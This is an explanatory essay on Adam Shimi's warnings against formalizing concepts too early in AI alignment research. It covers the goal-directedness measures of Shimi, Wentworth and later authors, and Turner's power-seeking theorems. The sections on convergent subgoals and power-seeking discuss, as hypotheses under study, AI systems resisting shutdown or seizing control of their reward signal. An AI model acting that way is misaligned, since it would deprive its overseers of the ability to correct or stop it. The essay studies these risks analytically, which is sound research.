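# Adam Shimi's "Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion" and the problem of formalizing too early in AI alignment research

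## What deconfusion is, and what mathematics is meant to do for it

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, use words like "agent", "goal" and "optimization" that still have no generally accepted definitions. An argument that uses these words can seem sound for weeks and then fail when a colleague asks what one of them means. Equations look like the solution to someone with mathematical training.

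In "Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion", a short post of 5 August 2021 on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi warned against formalizing too quickly. Formalizing means expressing an informal concept as a mathematical definition, formula or model. The phrase "premature formalization" comes from a discussion under a later post, not from Shimi's. It means fixing a mathematical definition before one understands the concept well enough to judge whether the definition fits. The term "deconfusion" predates Shimi's post.

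### MIRI's idea of deconfusion

The term "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described it in the institute's research update for that year as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

The first example is infinity. At ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty he was no longer confused in this way, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians worked out. For Cantor, two collections have the same size if their members pair off one to one. If you put eight new items at the front of the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, and move every old item back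 eight places, the longer list still pairs off with the original, so 8 plus infinity is infinity. But you can't subtract infinity from both sides, because taking one infinite collection away from another has no single answer. It can leave nothing, eight items, or infinitely many. Soares did not think he was a better mathematician than the best of 1700, who were as confused about infinity as he had been at ten, but he could learn from the people who had since done the work.

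Soares thought that conversations about the risks of AI had gone through something similar. By his account, even serious people in 1998 objected that the economy was already superintelligent, or that one could just unplug the machine, and conversations kept returning to the same points. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could get past all that by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This is an insider's view of progress, and someone who still thinks unplugging the machine is a fair answer will not agree that dropping it made anyone less confused.

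Plenty of confusion remained. One reason not to fear that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, will take over the world is that it reasons about a Go board and not about the world, but Soares could not say what it means for a system to reason about the real world. The system does not need the true laws of physics among its hypotheses, since ancient humans reasoned about the world without any notion of physical equations. Perhaps it has to build a small representation of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares could point toward part of the alignment problem but not say exactly what it was, and he wrote that precisely naming a problem is "half the battle".

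### What formalization adds

Soares used examples from the history of science to explain the role of mathematics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and reduced those pages to three lines. Archimedes did useful work in both integral and differential calculus long before calculus existed as a subject. In both cases, Soares argued, the field began to progress quickly only once somebody had formalized the intuition, because researchers could then communicate it to one another accurately.

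Soares told this simplified history to make a point, but it still offers two lessons. Faraday made his discoveries without equations, so a researcher who wants to stay informal for a while longer has a precedent in him. But his intuition was hard to pass on until Maxwell put it into mathematics, and an alignment researcher who never gets that far may leave behind intuitions that no one else formalizes.

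MIRI had been trying to supply the formal part for some years through what it called agent foundations, theoretical research on what agents are and how they reason. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described a formal understanding of an AI system as knowing precisely what problem the system should solve and precisely why one should expect this particular system to solve it. People can work on the first question, which is theoretical, before the system exists, but the second has to wait until it does.

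MIRI took computer chess as its model for how mathematics could help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no position in chess dictates the next move. Poe lacked the idea of a game tree, in which each position branches into all the legal replies and a machine can work back from the endings to find the best move. Claude Shannon described chess this way in 1950. Nobody can build the full tree, and Deep Blue, the program that eventually beat the human world champion, did not try to. Soares argued in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that the tree is useful anyway, because without it a programmer does not know what the practical shortcuts are approximating.

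The same essay gives probability theory as a second precedent. Soares wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tried for hundreds of years to formalize their notions of uncertainty and reasoned themselves into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others put the subject on firm foundations. Soares took this history as encouragement, but it also includes several centuries of formalizations that did not work.

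An example closer to alignment is the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. The informal idea is that an intelligent agent does well in many different environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over every environment that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so that simpler environments count for more. Soares and Fallenstein called this the type of formalization they were looking for, but described two problems with it. Because the agent receives the reward as part of its observations, it could score extremely well by seizing control of them, without doing what the reward was supposed to represent. The formula also treats agent and environment as separate things that exchange signals,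 whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

One could have raised both complaints informally, but the formula lets us identify the part each one concerns. The first is about V, and the second is about the set of environments in the sum. The formula seems to clarify vague talk of "intelligence" as Cantor's pairing clarifies talk of infinity, except that here the definition was useful because we could identify where it failed.

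Deconfusion need not end in a theory of this kind. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the reasons people give for MIRI's research and found several distinct claims that are made together. One is that a precise theory of rationality would let people build a safe agent from the ground up. A weaker one is that becoming much less confused about agency would help, even if the final theory is imprecise or never completed. They also report that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in reply, doubts that an imprecise theory can help at all, because too many steps separate it from a working system. MIRI's own work went beyond mathematics, since the new directions that Soares announced in 2018 involved writing software to test intuitions.

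Researchers in agent foundations are still looking for the field's basic definitions. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, described optimization as steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states, and asked for a formal definition that handles the key examples. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that researchers were still working out the right mathematical objects. A commenter on that essay objected that mathematics adds no rigor until we know that the model suits the problem.

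### Shimi's version

Shimi came to deconfusion from theoretical computer science. Shimi's doctoral thesis, *On the Power of Rounds* (2020), defended in Toulouse, is about the Heard-Of model, which describes networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds. Others had introduced the model as an abstraction of more familiar ones. Most of Shimi's work supplied the missing formal connection to those models and explained what the abstraction lost, rather than offering new algorithms or impossibility proofs, the field's usual results. Reviewers and advisors were interested but did not know what to do with it. Shimi decided that it had been deconfusion only later, while working on alignment.

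"Looking Deeper at Deconfusion", which Shimi posted on 13 June 2021, defines deconfusion as dissolving the confusion about a concept by reducing the concept to ideas one understands better, with an application in mind. An "application" can be any reason for wanting the clarified concept, including curiosity. Shimi knew the word would irritate theorists who are tired of justifying themselves, but included it because the purpose guides the search. One looks for the version of an intuition that helps with the task at hand, and doesn't need to find the essence of the concept.

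Demski had already noted in *Deconfusion*, the Alignment Forum's page on the term, that the method applies to any domain, not only foundational theory. Shimi's most everyday example is a cooking class in which the chef explained what different techniques do to food.

Shimi describes confusion by its symptoms. Confused people may contradict an earlier statement or slide between two meanings of a word without noticing. Their intuitions may cover only a few of the cases, or their disagreement with a colleague may never reach a point that would settle it. On this account, lacking a mathematical model is not the same as being confused, since people think clearly about many things without one. Ignorance that a textbook could cure does not count either. By that standard, the mathematicians of 1700 were confused, because nobody alive could have taught them what they were missing, while the ten-year-old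 Soares only needed a lesson.

There are three kinds of tools for dissolving confusion. A *handle* explains the confusing concept in clearer terms and is specific enough for people to criticize. The list of symptoms is a handle of the type Shimi calls an extensive definition, which defines a concept by examples. A *language* is a set of building blocks for making handles, needed when existing words keep proving inadequate. Shimi's examples include *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that introduced a new division of the alignment problem into whether the training objective is the right one and whether the trained system ends up pursuing it. A *translation* connects the confusing subject to a field that people have already clarified, through anything from a loose analogy to an exact isomorphism. Shimi knew of no translation in alignment research, but compared the idea to struggling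 to write a function in a program and then realizing that it is equivalent to an existing library function.

Handles range from very exact to very loose. Shimi thinks the best kind is a formal definition "with just the right number of degrees of freedom". A definition's degrees of freedom are the choices that the arguments for it leave open. The Legg-Hutter formula has one in K(μ), because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and the argument for favoring simple environments does not settle which language to use. Shimi says that anyone can write down a formal definition with a bit of practice, but that it is hard to argue that the definition captures the concept and that no other formal object follows from the same argument.

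Few concepts get that far, and many do not have to. If some choices remain open, the result can be a class of formal definitions instead of a single one. A definition in terms of simpler concepts may be enough for an argument about AI risk, even if a programmer could not implement it. A list of examples can serve as a first step, and even a story counts, since it fixes at least some elements of a scenario. Shimi would judge any of these by whether it fits the initial intuitions and helps with the application. Other researchers hold that anyone who truly understands a concept should be able to formalize it with little further effort. Shimi also applied the test of usefulness to his own account. He had planned to call the post "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", but dropped the title after a conversation with Soares because the account had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.

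By the summer of 2021 Shimi was applying these ideas to goal-directedness, the degree to which a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and the August post came partly out of mistakes in that work. The two traps it describes are studying a hasty definition instead of the concept and judging that definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Shimi wrote it for people with a background in mathematics or theoretical computer science, to whom equations feel more like real work than discussion does, and for newcomers who believe they must master a lot of mathematics before they can contribute. But Shimi encouraged philosophers and social scientists (except economists), who already distrust formalization, to build more mathematical models.

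## The first trap: studying an ad hoc definition instead of the concept

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* opens with a researcher whose argument seemed to make perfect sense but failed. Perhaps a colleague found a flaw, or perhaps people disagreed about the terms, so that the claim was trivially right on one reading and trivially wrong on another. The researcher has nothing left to build on and doesn't clearly understand why the argument failed. They remember their doctorate in theoretical computer science, where they could check solutions systematically, conclude that they should have started with mathematics, and fill their notebook with equations.

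Shimi calls this habit "obsessive formalization". The researcher quickly writes down a formula that roughly matches the idea and, relieved to be doing formal science again, doesn't thoroughly check that it fits the concept. The formula has properties to explore and prove things about, so it becomes the object of study. The resulting theorems may all be correct and still not apply to the original concept.

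Shimi thinks the impulse is healthy in moderation, since it drives deconfusion. But people grow attached to a formula they have built and stop looking for cases where it fails. Researchers in a hurry also tend not to ask what the concept is for, although its intended use could rule out many candidate formulas. Shimi admitted to making both mistakes in the work on goal-directedness.

### Shimi's statistics for goal-directedness

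The work in question is Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), which proposed studying goal-directedness in two steps. The first step was to find which questions about a system's complete behavior determine how goal-directed it is, assuming unlimited computing power and knowledge of what the system would do in every situation. The second was to work out how to answer those questions from the system's internal structure. Because nobody can read a complete record of behavior, Shimi proposed summarizing it with a handful of numbers.

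The system is a program that receives observations and returns actions in a finite set of simulated environments. A goal is a rule that specifies which states to reach in each environment. The shortest program for the goal has to be simpler than the shortest program for the system. Otherwise, one could call whatever the system does its goal.

Every goal then gets four scores. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, which helps compare goals that otherwise score alike. Generalization is the share of environments and starting points from which the system reaches the goal, minus a correction for goals that are easy to reach, since any system succeeds if every state counts as a goal state. Efficiency compares the system's speed with that of an optimal policy. If the best route takes 10 steps and the system takes 20, the score is 0.5.

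The fourth score, explainability, adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. Shimi's version uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach a second program to reach the goal. This program has estimates of how much each action is worth, and explainability depends on how far the system's actions fall short of the best ones by those estimates. A separate number for the whole system measures how well a simple mechanical model predicts its actions. If that model predicts them as well as the goal does, there isn't much reason to talk about a goal.

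Shimi said that some of the settings were guesses. He did not know how to choose the correction for easy goals, or how much better than random the second program had to be. The post still uses the scores to suggest that a system has one representative goal if that goal generalizes about twice as well as the next-best goal. It then raises the question of what to conclude when two goals both generalize far better than the rest. It is hard to tell whether such puzzles are about goal-directedness or only about the formulas.

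The post was also a rewrite of an earlier version titled "A Behavioral Definition of Goal-Directedness". The new version kept most of the formulas but presented them as "sufficient statistics" rather than as a definition.

### Wentworth's two objections

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Shimi had misunderstood the new term. A sufficient statistic summarizes everything in some data that bears on a question. For example, if measurements come from a normal distribution, their average and the average of their squares contain all the information the measurements provide about the next one, so we could throw the individual numbers away. To claim that the scores were a sufficient statistic for goal-directedness, Shimi had to argue that nothing else about a system could matter, but had argued only that each score is relevant, which is much easier to show.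 Shimi conceded the point.

The second objection was that the formulas are arbitrary. Wentworth took the one behind explainability as an example:

deviation = (1/T) Σ_t [max_a q(s_t, a) − q(s_t, a_t)] / max_a q(s_t, a)

Here q(s, a) is the second program's estimate of the value of action a in state s, a_t is the action the system took at step t, and T is the number of steps. At each step, the formula divides the gap between the best value and the chosen action's value by the best value, and then it averages the results over all steps. Wentworth asked why the formula doesn't take logarithms first or add 3 to the denominator.

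Another reason to reject this formula is that the zero point of a value scale means nothing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the average of some utility function u. But these preferences determine u only up to replacement by au + b, where a is positive. So adding a constant to u doesn't change what the agent prefers, much as temperature can be measured from a different zero.

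Some illustrative numbers show the damage. Suppose the best action is worth 2 and the chosen one 1. The deviation is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Now add 8 to both values. The preferences are the same and so is the action, but the deviation is (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1, and the goal suddenly seems to explain the behavior far better. (Multiplying both values by 8 does no harm, since 8/16 is still 0.5.)

Shimi's choice of reward causes a problem even without a shift. The reward is −1 for every step spent outside the goal, so the values are negative. If the best action leads to the goal in two steps and the chosen action in four, the formula as Wentworth quotes it gives (−2 + 4)/(−2) = −1. This negative deviation wrongly implies that the chosen action is better than the best one.

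Wentworth warned Shimi not to focus too much on this one flaw. When several formulas that are not equivalent look equally plausible as measures of a concept, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody understands the concept well enough to say which. Such a formula is a proxy, a measure that usually tracks the concept but stops tracking it under optimization. A training process that rewarded high explainability could favor an enormous constant in q without making the system pursue its goal any more closely. Wentworth compared using the scores to judging an AI's actions by how often a human presses an approval button.

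Shimi's first defense was that a concrete claim is productive even if one cannot prove it, because people can ask of any question about goals whether these properties are enough to frame it and, if not, what is missing. I think this defense has some merit. The objection about the added constant concerns the formula's denominator, so nobody could have raised it against the sentence "the goal explains the behavior well". But the defense relies on somebody doing the checking, and in this case a reader did it rather than the person who wrote the formula. The complaint about sufficiency could also have been made without a formula, since it depended only on the meaning of a technical term.

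Another commenter asked whether a lower score was supposed to mean a safer system. Shimi could say only that a system with a single goal that generalizes far better than any other seemed riskier. He couldn't answer in general because he had not started from what the concept was for, and he listed its applications only later. After a private conversation with Wentworth, Shimi wrote in the same thread that he now agreed with him.

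### The argument against ad hoc definitions

The exchange prompted Wentworth to write a post on the dangers of ad hoc mathematical definitions. An ad hoc definition is one formula picked from many that match some intuitions about a concept equally well. The post's central comparison, which came from Shimi, likens the intuitive arguments for a definition to a set of equations and the definition to a solution.

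We expect a concept to have many properties, but we have put only a few of them into words. We list those few and look for a formula that satisfies them. If only one formula does, and if some formula captures the concept, then this must be it. The properties we never listed should then hold as well, and if one doesn't, our intuition about it was wrong. But if many formulas satisfy the list, they can differ in every other property, and we have no reason to think that the one we picked has the rest of the properties we expect. This may not matter in ordinary cases, but it does under optimization, because an optimizer or an adversary will end up in the cases where the formula and the concept differ.

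Wentworth illustrated this with a fable set at Bell Telephone in the early twentieth century. The company must build a secure communication system for the military, in which the signal an enemy can see carries no information about the secret message. Its engineers measure information by the square of Karl Pearson's correlation coefficient, so they design the system to have zero correlation between the signal and the message. A few years later, a colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages.

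For example, suppose the visible signal X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the secret Y is X squared. The average of X is 0, and so is the average of X times Y, since the positive and negative cubes cancel. The correlation is therefore 0, even though anyone who sees X knows Y exactly.

Squared correlation looked reasonable because it is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when they are identical. The squared correlation of e^X and e^Y also meets both conditions, as do many other measures. The engineers could patch their design by requiring that X squared, the sine of Y and more and more other functions also be uncorrelated. If they required this of all functions, they would be requiring full independence, which is the same as zero *mutual information*, the measure that Claude Shannon offers them in the fable.

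Mutual information is the average number of bits needed to send one variable, minus the average number needed if the receiver already knows the other. In the example, Y is 1 or 4 with equal chance, so sending it takes 1 bit, or 0 bits if the receiver already knows X. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit. Wentworth held that, with a couple of approximations, this argument fully determines the formula.

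Many concepts may be too vague to have a single correct formula. In that case, Wentworth said, the arguments should determine the right set of formulas, or the right amount of vagueness. If the concept is a circle and the arguments only specify a sphere, picking a random circle on the sphere is still ad hoc.

### When the unique formula also misfits

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that mutual information doesn't match the intuitive idea either. The commenter's example uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Someone computes hash(X) and hash(X + 1) for a random number X, then deletes X. The two results have high mutual information because someone with unlimited computing power could use the first to find X and then predict the second, but to anyone else they look unrelated.

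Correlation missed a link that an enemy could exploit. Mutual information errs in the other direction, because it counts a link that no real enemy could detect. The second error is safer for a designer of secret codes, but requiring zero mutual information would rule out much of the encryption in use today, which depends on the link between message and signal being too hard to compute.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same complaint about Shannon's theory as a whole, which assumes observers with unlimited computing power. For observers with a time limit, they look for the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the bits still needed to specify the data given the program. They call the program's length "epiplexity", which measures the structure such an observer can learn, and the remaining bits "time-bounded entropy", which measures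 the part that looks random.

Finzi and colleagues then apply this to a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If the generator turns k seed bits into n output bits, the output's Shannon entropy is only k, but they prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity nearly constant. For example, a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed would have only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but would look like almost a million random bits to any realistic observer.

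Shannon's formula was the unique solution to equations that did not include computing power. Being the only solution doesn't prove that the equations describe the concept one had in mind. Another commenter gave an example unrelated to computing. Suppose someone has picked a number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd or even gives 1 bit, as does learning whether it is above 5½, but only the second helps if a close guess has some value. The hash-function commenter advised keeping track of the direction in which a formula errs, which seems useful even to someone who never finds the perfect formula.

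### Later measures of goal-directedness

Later work on goal-directedness repaired the flaw that Wentworth found. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also started from Dennett's idea. They ask how well one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U, with more or less skill. For each level of average utility that is attainable, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. Then they find the policy in this family that best predicts the actual behavior, and measure how much better it does than uniform guessing:

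MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the family, D ranges over the system's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at each. The probability π′(D) takes into account what the system observes. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U with aU + b, for any nonzero a, does not change the score, so Wentworth's added constant has no effect. An older method from the same family lacks this property if one simply plugs in a utility function, because doubling the utilities then makes the mouse look more goal-directed.

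But the proof also covers negative values of a, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and describe an easy correction, but leave it out for simplicity. The larger choice of which variables the utility function may depend on also remains open. Any system that acts without randomness is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

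Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, including work by Shimi and others, confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result)

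Adding a constant to every result doesn't change this score either. If random actions earn 0, the system earns 1 and the best possible result is 2, the score is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 after adding 8 to all three. Everitt and colleagues estimated the best possible result by testing language models on subtasks, such as judging a block's height from noisy measurements, and then tested them on whole tasks, such as building the tallest tower. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, did not fully use their abilities. They often took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task.

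These two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a poor sense of smell and cannot do better. Its MEG is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, but its GD is 1, the maximum. By Wentworth's standard, at least one formula must be wrong if both are meant to capture the same concept. It seems more likely that the word "goal-directedness" had covered two concepts, and that one formula captures how strongly the behavior points to a goal while the other captures how fully the system uses its abilities.

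Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their weaker cases against MEG is that, if there is no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for it. MEG is 0 whenever the system cannot affect the outcome, but MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of a goal, so a 0 here only means that the behavior provides no evidence of a goal.

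Granularity is a harder problem. Before computing anything, someone has to decide whether to describe the mouse as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the formula doesn't help with that choice. A second mouse adds another difficulty, because each animal's best move now depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that such a measure describes the fit between a system and someone's model of it. They accept that it can still be useful in suitable settings, and it may be enough for some applications even though it falls short of defining the concept.

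Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. They had a language model navigate small mazes. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. One could call this a second goal or a distraction, and the moves alone don't show which it is. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity and decoded from it a rough map of the model's own position and the target. The map shows that the model represents the target, but a system can represent a place without trying to get there.

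Levine likewise treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as work still to do, and notes that, without further assumptions, the same behavior fits many combinations of the two. A mouse that runs left when the cheese is on the right may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese and be wrong about where it is. Shimi's plan was to define goal-directedness from complete behavior first and look inside the system later. But if two combinations of goals and beliefs produce the same actions in every environment, no statistic of behavior can distinguish them, however good the arguments for its formula.

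## Five heuristics, and the second trap of borrowed mathematical standards

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* offers five heuristics to keep researchers from becoming too attached to a formula, though Shimi had no sure way to prevent it. Some come from researchers he admired and others from his own practice. He had only experience to support them, but they take little effort to try.

The simplest heuristic is to notice when one feels certain about a formalization and to be very suspicious of that feeling. The suspicion corrects for the overconfidence that a clean formula produces. Shimi doesn't want researchers to drop every definition they can't fully justify.

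Suspecting a formalization doesn't show where it is wrong, so Shimi also recommends a pre-mortem: imagining that the formalization is wrong and looking for where it fails. This works better if one can act like someone who really believes it is wrong. Shimi had recently looked for cases in which his own formalization of goal-directedness barely separated a goal from its opposite. Such cases are worth looking for, since the 2024 measure MEG gives a goal and its opposite the same score.

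Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, advised Shimi to refuse to formalize for a while. Garrabrant's work involves the kind of abstraction common in category theory, a very general branch of mathematics. Category theorists do everything formally, but Garrabrant keeps ideas and problems vague until they take their final form. Meanwhile, one can list positive and negative examples of the concept or try to explain it without mathematics. For goal-directedness, an average chess player might go on the positive list and a program that makes random legal moves on the negative one. Any formula that scores the random player higher is then suspect.

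A commenter asked whether drawing a diagram counts as formalizing. Shimi hadn't considered it, but doubted that his warning applied to diagrams, since they don't attract people the way formalisms do and don't follow mathematical standards.

Wentworth's contribution was to formalize for one application at a time. The researcher picks one use for the concept, works out what it requires and which parts are hard, and ignores the other intuitions for now. Unifying the results comes later. In the comments, Wentworth added that this later step is essential. He generally doesn't expect a good result from fewer than three use-cases, and compared the process to triangulating a point on a map. One starts with a single case because constraints are easier to recognize in context, and then carries each constraint over to the other cases to see what it looks like there. When another commenter suggested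 choosing cases that are as independent as possible, Wentworth agreed. He looks for cases that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. (On a map, two sightings from almost the same spot hardly narrow down the position.)

The remaining heuristic, which extends this one, is to build many toy models, contradictory ones if possible. A researcher might settle for a single formula, but has to find out why two interesting ones disagree. The conflict between MEG and the measure from Everitt and colleagues is useful in this way. Building models early need not conflict with Garrabrant's advice to wait, because the main danger of formalizing early is attachment to one formula, and people with five rough models that can't all be right are less likely to get attached.

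### What four applications require of goal-directedness

Shimi had once argued against starting from applications, even though he believed that applications should drive deconfusion. He reasoned that arguments about AI risk rely on the intuitive notion of goal-directedness, so anyone who works backward from such an argument only arrives at the intuition they wanted to formalize and might as well start there. In a follow-up post, *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi withdrew this argument and thanked Wentworth for pushing him. The post discusses four applications, each of which rules out some definitions.

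The first is convergent subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, which help with almost any final goal. Without them, even a very capable AI would let people shut it down. The classic argument is that most goals lead to these subgoals, so Shimi wanted high goal-directedness to be necessary, but not sufficient, for having them. A definition fails if a system that resists shutdown to finish its task gets a low score.

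Another application Shimi had in mind was replacing optimal policies with goal-directedness plus some level of competence. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Researchers often use optimal policies to represent AI systems with goals because such policies are easy to reason about. But for most real tasks nobody can compute one, and even AlphaGo doesn't play perfectly. Optimal behavior may also depend on subtle tricks that only an exhaustive search would find. Studying a danger that appears only at the optimum is probably a waste of time. If the danger also appears in merely competent systems, researchers who wait for optimality will notice it too late.

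This requires a definition that includes the competent systems people build but still excludes some policies. It also led Shimi back to an early impression that goal-directedness is more about really trying than succeeding. An average chess player, for example, tries to win and often fails. This example counts against the efficiency score from Shimi's earlier post, which penalizes a system for being slower than an optimal one.

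The third application concerns inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization* discussed this in terms of "mesa-optimizers", learned systems that themselves search for good solutions. The term kept confusing readers, and Shimi thought it was too narrow, because a system could pursue a goal without any explicit internal search. He wanted goal-directedness to be a sufficient condition for the paper's arguments to apply. Combined with the requirement from convergent subgoals, this means the definition must cover every system that has those subgoals and exclude any system that is free of the inner alignment problem.

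The last application is to approval-directed systems, which choose whatever action they expect an overseer to approve of. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah had both suggested that these are less goal-directed than systems that simply maximize something. Shimi agreed but couldn't explain why, so he required any definition of goal-directedness to give them a lower score. This is the weakest of the four constraints, because the intuition behind it might be wrong.

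Four applications should be enough by Wentworth's standard, but these are not very independent. Convergent subgoals also help decide which policies to exclude when replacing optimality, and they are part of the reason for thinking that approval-directed systems are different. If the intuition about subgoals is mistaken, several of the constraints will be wrong in the same direction. Shimi's post ends with a list of things to try rather than a new definition. A commenter later asked for a retrospective on what Shimi had done right and wrong in the whole project, and Shimi replied that he could probably write one after some rereading.

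### Complexity, elegance and generality

A researcher who avoids getting attached to a formula can still judge it by the wrong standards. Mathematicians value complex objects, elegance and generality, and Shimi thinks none of these is a good measure of whether a formalization clarifies a concept.

In Shimi's experience, most deconfusion needs only graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. Advanced mathematics may still be crucial for studying the formalization afterward, just as number theorists use complex analysis to prove simple statements about whole numbers. Elegance, or doing a lot with very little, is welcome, but accuracy comes first. An elegant model that loses a crucial detail can still serve as a simplified version if people remember what is missing. Someone whose problem involves only Euclidean space doesn't need to generalize the result by finding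 the exact axioms under which it holds in every topological space. Shimi rarely saw such unnecessary generality in published work, but the standard harms newcomers, who think they must be able to handle the most general question when undergraduate mathematics would do.

Shimi gave three examples of good work with simple tools:

- Alex Turner formalized power-seeking through symmetry. If one swaps the rewards of different outcomes around, most arrangements favor keeping options open.
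- Wentworth formalized abstraction with causal diagrams and basic probability. An abstraction, on this account, is a summary of one part of the world that keeps only what matters to distant parts.
- Garrabrant formalized time and causality with set theory and basic probability. He split a set of possible worlds into independent factors and asked which factors each variable depends on.

Shimi also acknowledged a possible counterexample, Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. It describes how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses fully captures its environment. The agent uses sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst case. Infra-Bayesianism relies on measure theory and functional analysis, which are not basic mathematics. Shimi guessed that Kosoy's applications needed these more advanced tools. He thought a simpler version might be possible, but did not know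 the subject well enough to judge.

### Did simple mathematics prevent misfit?

Turner and four co-authors presented the power-seeking results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state of the world and R is a random reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. V*_R(s) is the total reward an optimal policy earns starting from s, where the reward at each step counts γ times as much as it would have one step earlier. E_R is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

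For example, suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent in a room with two states can stay put or move between them, so it can choose the better one. The better of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the agent has more power there.

The theorems count arrangements of rewards, so they don't depend on a particular distribution. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the shutdown state and the room's two states. A patient agent prefers shutdown only in the two arrangements where shutdown has reward 3, and prefers the room in the other four.

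This mathematics is simple, but the paper also treats optimal policies as a "reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents, which is the substitution Shimi's applications post warned against. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo had objected to Turner that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner first defended the formalization as a simplification that researchers could refine, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening had made the work much less impactful. A 2022 sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimality and derives similar tendencies for many kinds of decision-makers, if changing a parameter can redirect them toward different outcomes. Turner still likes the theorems, but believes the first paper wrongly assumed that trained agents aim for reward.

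The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raised a different problem by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, its power in the example above is 10/11, and by the theorem most reward functions favor going there. We could then make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. The objection that an intelligent agent would see all these states as much the same implies that counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the argument about shutdown also relies on counting them. In Shimi's terms, the division of the world into states is a degree of freedom that the theorem leaves open.

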